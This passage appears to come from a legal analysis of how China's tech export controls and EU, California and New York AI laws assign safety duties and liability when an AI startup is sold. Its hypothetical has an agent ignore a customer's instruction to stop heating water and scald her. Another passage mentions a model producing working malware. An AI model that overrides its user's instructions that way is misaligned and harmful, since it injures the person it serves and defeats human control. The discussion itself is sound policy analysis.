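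The buyer could instead hire the 40 engineers and license the code, while Wu keeps the company. China's rules would probably still apply, because the licence could itself be a restricted export. Dechert also expects closer scrutiny of hiring deals that involve teams from China (*2026 FDI and National Security Review*, 2026). A careful buyer would make clearance in China a condition of closing and pay the founders only afterwards.

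### American money and two governments' claims

China has reportedly also tried to limit American money at an earlier stage. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the NDRC told several private companies, including the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, to turn down American capital in their funding rounds unless the government approved it. The account comes from unnamed sources. The outbound regulations can't be the basis for this instruction, since they govern only Chinese investment abroad.

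A startup like Wu's can therefore reassure American investors by moving out of China, but under the Chinese rules the move may be an unlicensed export and a reason to review the startup's sale.

Article 22 could make the conflict worse because it requires people and organisations in China to follow Chinese rules on secrets, data and technology exports before giving material to a foreign investigation. Some material may also need official approval. If the US Treasury asked Wu's investors where the agent was developed, the best evidence might be in Beijing, and an American investor might be unable to prove that its investment was legal. Morrison Foerster adds that reversing an offshore restructuring could require an export licence from another country. For example, if Wu's Singapore team had added controlled American technology to the agent, China could order the agent's return while American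 law forbade it.

The regulations also allow China to retaliate against discriminatory restrictions on its investors. Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that this was "the real story". He and Reuters focus on American restrictions on Chinese capital, so it is less clear whether China could punish an American fund for obeying limits on the fund's own investments.

China's defenders reply that other countries control technology exports too. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), argues that regular updates to the catalogue stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. The comparison is fair, and the October draft has clearer thresholds than the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. But the comparison doesn't answer the complaint that a founder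 can't yet find out whether Article 15 applies to her.

The conflict between the two governments mainly affects founders who build in China first and look for American money later. A company that stays in China and raises money there has little to fear from American outbound investment rules. Founders who start a company abroad with newly developed technology have a better argument against Chinese control.

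Most of the wider effects are still predictions. The reversal of the Manus sale and the new duty to register exports are documented, but reports of the instruction on American capital come from anonymous sources. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada predicts that startups will stop relying on Singapore and that cautious companies will ask China for permission even when the law may not require it. A trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) thinks the registration rule could affect investments and company sales, particularly in biopharmaceuticals. No penalty under Article 13 or Article 15 is publicly known.

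### What the rules could do to safety work

MOFCOM justifies the October controls partly on safety grounds. Its spokesperson said that some AI tools could help attackers break into critical systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human direction. The proposal came while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

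The exemption for public technology should leave published safety research largely unaffected. Work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources would get automatic licences, which could cover much cooperation on testing. The spokesperson did not specifically mention first publication, so a researcher whose paper describes an unpublished restricted technique might want advice before submitting it to a foreign journal.

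Test methods are harder to classify. The draft does not obviously cover a list of questions that checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But it would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. A red team may build such tools to learn what a model can do. A Chinese laboratory could probably tell a foreign partner that its model had written working malware, but might not be allowed to share the system that produced the result. It is unclear whether the automatic licence for joint research could ever apply to a banned technology.

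Officials have mentioned no exemption specifically for safety staff. An engineer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests may know as much about its unpublished training methods as a colleague who makes it more capable, so Article 13 could apply equally if their employer sent either of them to Singapore. A foreign buyer could also lose access to the safety engineer's knowledge before the deal closes. The buyer could test the startup's agent through an ordinary account, but might need a licence before she could explain how the safeguards work.

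A laboratory can exempt a test method from the proposed controls by publishing it. That would work well for a method of scoring medical advice, but publishing a tool that writes malware would also give it to attackers.

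## AI safety laws and product liability when a model changes owner

After a sale passes any government review, AI safety statutes determine who must keep the model safe, and product liability law determines who pays if it hurts somebody. California's safety statute took effect in January 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026, and New York's safety statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws contain few rules about changes of ownership, so the buyer's and seller's duties and liability after a deal mostly depend on how each law defines the companies it covers.

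### The EU AI Act: duties of the provider

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. A company can be a provider wherever it is based and even if it charges nothing for the model.

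Under the EU AI Act, providers must normally document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model.

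A share purchase does not change who holds the provider's duties under the EU AI Act, because the provider is still the same company. An asset purchase is harder to classify. The Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, and a company that buys an existing model's weights neither developed the model nor was the first to offer it. On a literal reading, the seller remains the provider of a model it can no longer test or repair, and the buyer who runs it has none of a provider's duties.

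The Act avoids this problem for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because Article 25 makes anyone who puts their own name on one its provider. The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models. The Commission would probably reject the literal reading. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for a provider to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and only a company with the weights can do that. But no court is known to have ruled on this.

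Under the guidelines, a buyer also becomes a provider if it changes the model in a way that significantly affects its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the buyer's extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26 operations.

This test measures the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its danger. A buyer could remove much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the threshold computing power. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative, and a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests arguably poses a different systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat the buyer as a provider even below the threshold.

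A sale to an American firm can also create a duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Article 54 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires providers from outside the EU to do this before placing a model on the market there. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy available to officials for ten years after the model's release. For a model with systemic risk, this documentation includes evaluation results, so European officials could still obtain some of the startup's safety record even if everything else moved to California.

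### The Code of Practice

Many providers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission accepts its safety chapter as a way to comply with the systemic-risk duties. Signatories commit to create, implement and update a safety and security framework, according to the EU AI Act website's summary.

The Code does not appear to contain any provision on a change of ownership, but two of its general commitments would be relevant. Signatories must reassess their framework if they have reason to think something has seriously undermined it or their ability to follow it. They must also give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and computing power. Both commitments would plausibly apply if a signatory lost most of its safety team to a buyer. Inflection's 2023 policy contained no comparable commitments.

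The signature stays with the company that gave it, as the earlier voluntary commitments did, so a firm that buys only the model would have to sign for itself or show in some other way that it complies. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025.

### California: how a purchase makes a small developer large

California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, including a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths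 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. So if a firm with $20 billion in revenue buys a frontier startup with $40 million, the startup becomes large, even if its staff and model stay the same. It can then be fined up to $1 million per violation. The statute sets fines only for large developers, so a small one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

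The statute does not specify whether a buyer's revenue before the purchase counts. The most natural reading is that it does, which would make the startup large on the day the sale closes, with no grace period. The statute also does not define "control". A majority shareholder clearly has it, and a firm like Meta, which owns 49 percent of Scale AI but has no votes, probably does not. A licence-and-hire deal normally gives the buyer no control, so the startup stays small.

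A framework under SB 53 is harder to abandon than the voluntary promises in earlier deals. A new owner can rewrite it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A large developer that kept an old framework on its website after losing the staff to carry it out would be breaking the law. But *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that neither state explicitly requires any specific test, so a new owner could adopt a weaker framework and comply with it.

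SB 53 has no clause on selling a model. It treats whoever trained the model as the frontier developer, so a firm that only bought the weights may have no duties. The gap is smaller for a buyer that has already trained its own frontier models, because its framework must cover all "its" frontier models, which probably include purchased ones. The law is also unclear about a buyer that has never trained a frontier model but fine-tunes a purchased one. It counts the original training run toward whether the result is a frontier model, but it also seems to require that the developer itself used that much computing power.

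### New York: the clause that disappeared

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions, but covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. An earlier version published by the New York State Legislature also covered the sale of a model. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none of them, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the seller's duties. This clause was still in the bill when it went to the governor, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

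The enacted law doesn't contain the clause on transfers. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment that made them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Legislature, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The drafters may have left the clause out by accident when they adopted California's wording.

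New York requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners, which California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement on file. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. If its parent is publicly traded, it lists only holders of 50 percent or more. Every large frontier developer must renew its statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts materially change. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

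New York officials should therefore learn about many sales, though the law gives them no power to stop one. The law is less clear about who must file after an asset purchase. The duty to file falls on a large frontier developer, meaning a company that trained such a model, but the penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines, without a filing. The office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will run the programme could settle this through its power to make rules.

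The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is also much shorter than California's. Developers have 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning facts that give them reason to believe one has. The deadline is 24 hours in both states if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### Does whistleblower protection follow staff to a new employer?

Staff who change employer in a deal may know about faults that their old company never fixed. European law protects them best. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which covers people whose jobs have ended, to reports of breaches of the Act, as long as they learned of the breach through their work. The directive prohibits retaliation in any work-related context, which seems broad enough to include a new employer in Europe. An engineer who has moved to San Francisco might find the directive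 much harder to use against an American company.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to certain officials or managers. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The text does not mention former employees. It also protects only reports about the frontier developer's own activities, so a tester hired away from a startup has no clear protection if her new employer punishes her for reporting the startup. If the new employer has never trained a frontier model, SB 53 doesn't protect her there. She may still have rights under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

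The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although an early draft had one that covered contractors and unpaid advisers. New York's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The safety statutes do not provide for compensation. A person injured in Europe would rely on national laws implementing the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

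The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that this caused her harm, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. She can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The company cannot limit this liability by contract, so a cap like the one in Manus's terms, which was three months' fees, would not limit her claim.

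The manufacturer is liable, and the term is defined more broadly than "provider" is in the AI Act. It includes anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on the product. A firm that buys a model and sells it under its own brand is therefore liable for it, even if it did none of the training.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Because this test depends on risk rather than computing power, fine-tuning that makes an agent act dangerously could easily meet it while using far less compute than the one-third test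 for AI providers requires.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Software that customers use through a website may have no importer, which leaves the representative. The directive defines a representative as someone with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the manufacturer. An AI Act representative appears to fit that definition, although its tasks concern documents and it may never have worked on the product. A firm asked to become one after an acquisition would be wise to insist on an indemnity.

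Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. But the order covers only evidence the defendant has, so after a sale it would not cover evaluation results and incident logs that only the other company kept.

The directive does not treat pure information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. It is still unclear whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice counts as faulty software or as bad information.

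### One startup, three deals

Suppose Orvault, an invented startup in Lyon, trains one large model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has 60 staff and €40 million in revenue, and has signed the Code of Practice. In January 2027 it launches an agent that manages household equipment, and offers it in France, California and New York. On 1 March it makes a deal with Tarrant, a publicly traded American firm with $20 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model.

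In April, the company running the agent fine-tunes it to ask for permission less often. In May, a customer named Léa tells the agent to stop heating the water at her home in Lyon. The agent keeps heating it, and the water badly scalds her.

| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and testing, EU | Orvault | Unclear: probably Tarrant, but literally Orvault | Orvault |
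| Safety framework, California and New York | Orvault, which is now large | Possibly nobody | Nobody: Orvault is small and Tarrant has trained no frontier model |
| Incident report, EU | Orvault | Unclear, for the same reason as the framework | Orvault |
| Incident report, California and New York | Orvault, if this was a "loss of control" | Possibly nobody | Orvault, on the same condition, but with no fine if it fails |
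| Compensation for Léa | Orvault | Tarrant, and perhaps Orvault as well | Orvault |

#### Tarrant buys the shares

Orvault is still the provider, the frontier developer and the manufacturer. Because it is based in France, it needs no representative in the EU. Its new obligations arise under American law, because Tarrant's revenue makes Orvault a large frontier developer there. Orvault needs a framework that satisfies both states, and it must name Tarrant in a New York filing. Its European framework should meet many of the same requirements.

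Léa's accident could require three reports. The Code gives Orvault 15 days to tell the EU's AI Office about serious harm to a person's health. California and New York do not limit their reporting duties to accidents inside the state, so an injury in Lyon may count under their laws too. But neither state defines "loss of control", so Orvault could argue that an agent that ignores one instruction is just a faulty product.

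Tarrant does not have to compensate Léa merely because it owns Orvault. It would become a manufacturer if it put its own name on the agent. If it also had Orvault develop the next model and released it under the Tarrant name, Tarrant would be the model's provider and would need a European representative, a role it could give to Orvault.

#### Tarrant buys the model and the agent

Here Orvault sells the weights, code, test records, brand and customer contracts, and keeps the money. The April fine-tuning uses far too little computing power to make Tarrant a provider under the one-third test. Orvault may still be the provider, even though it has no access to the model and might first hear of Léa's injury from a journalist.

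Under the two American states' laws, Orvault trained a frontier model but has since sold it to Tarrant, which has trained nothing. New York's abandoned clause would have made Tarrant responsible, provided that Orvault kept no rights at all. The sale contract can require Tarrant to maintain a framework and report incidents, but only Orvault could enforce that promise, and it would have little reason to.

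Léa's position is better than the regulators'. Tarrant sells the agent under a trademark it now owns, and its fine-tuning arguably made the product more dangerous, so it probably counts as a manufacturer on both grounds. Orvault may be liable as well, because it put the agent on the market. Orvault would reply that the defect appeared in April, when it no longer controlled the software. If both are liable, Léa can recover the full amount from either, so she could still collect from Tarrant if Orvault has already paid the sale price out to its shareholders. She would also depend less on the successor-liability exceptions that an American claimant might need.

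She may still have to enforce a French judgment in the United States, unless Tarrant has an importer or representative in Europe. Tarrant now holds the test records, so a disclosure order against Orvault alone might produce very little.

French law automatically transfers employment contracts when a business changes hands and keeps its identity, so the staff may move to the buyer, whereas in America they would stay behind. If Tarrant takes over the whole operation, Orvault's safety testers could become Tarrant's employees whether or not the sale contract lists them. If Tarrant buys only the weights, the testers probably remain with Orvault.

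#### Tarrant hires the team and licenses the model

Suppose Tarrant hires 45 of the 60 staff, including every safety tester, and takes a non-exclusive licence. This is the clearest case legally, because Orvault keeps all its European duties and remains liable to Léa. It is also the worst in practice, because the remaining 15 people have to test the model, investigate the accident and explain old evaluation results to a court. The AI Act does not reduce a provider's duties when its experts leave. Orvault could ask Tarrant to lend some of them back, as Microsoft did for Inflection, but it would need to put that in the contract before they go.

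Tarrant is not liable to Léa merely because it hired the people who built the agent. She would have to show that Tarrant had some part in the product, much as Megan Garcia tried to show with Google. If Tarrant builds the licensed model into its own product and sells that product in Europe, Tarrant is the new product's manufacturer, and Orvault may share the liability as the maker of a defective component. Orvault could then have to pay for accidents involving a product it neither designed nor controls.

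In California and New York, Tarrant does not have to publish a framework until its new team begins training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations. Tarrant becomes a large frontier developer that day, and SB 53 begins to protect the former Orvault testers who assess its risks if they report a danger in the new model. The law does not clearly protect them if they report a danger in the old model, which is still running in Lyon.
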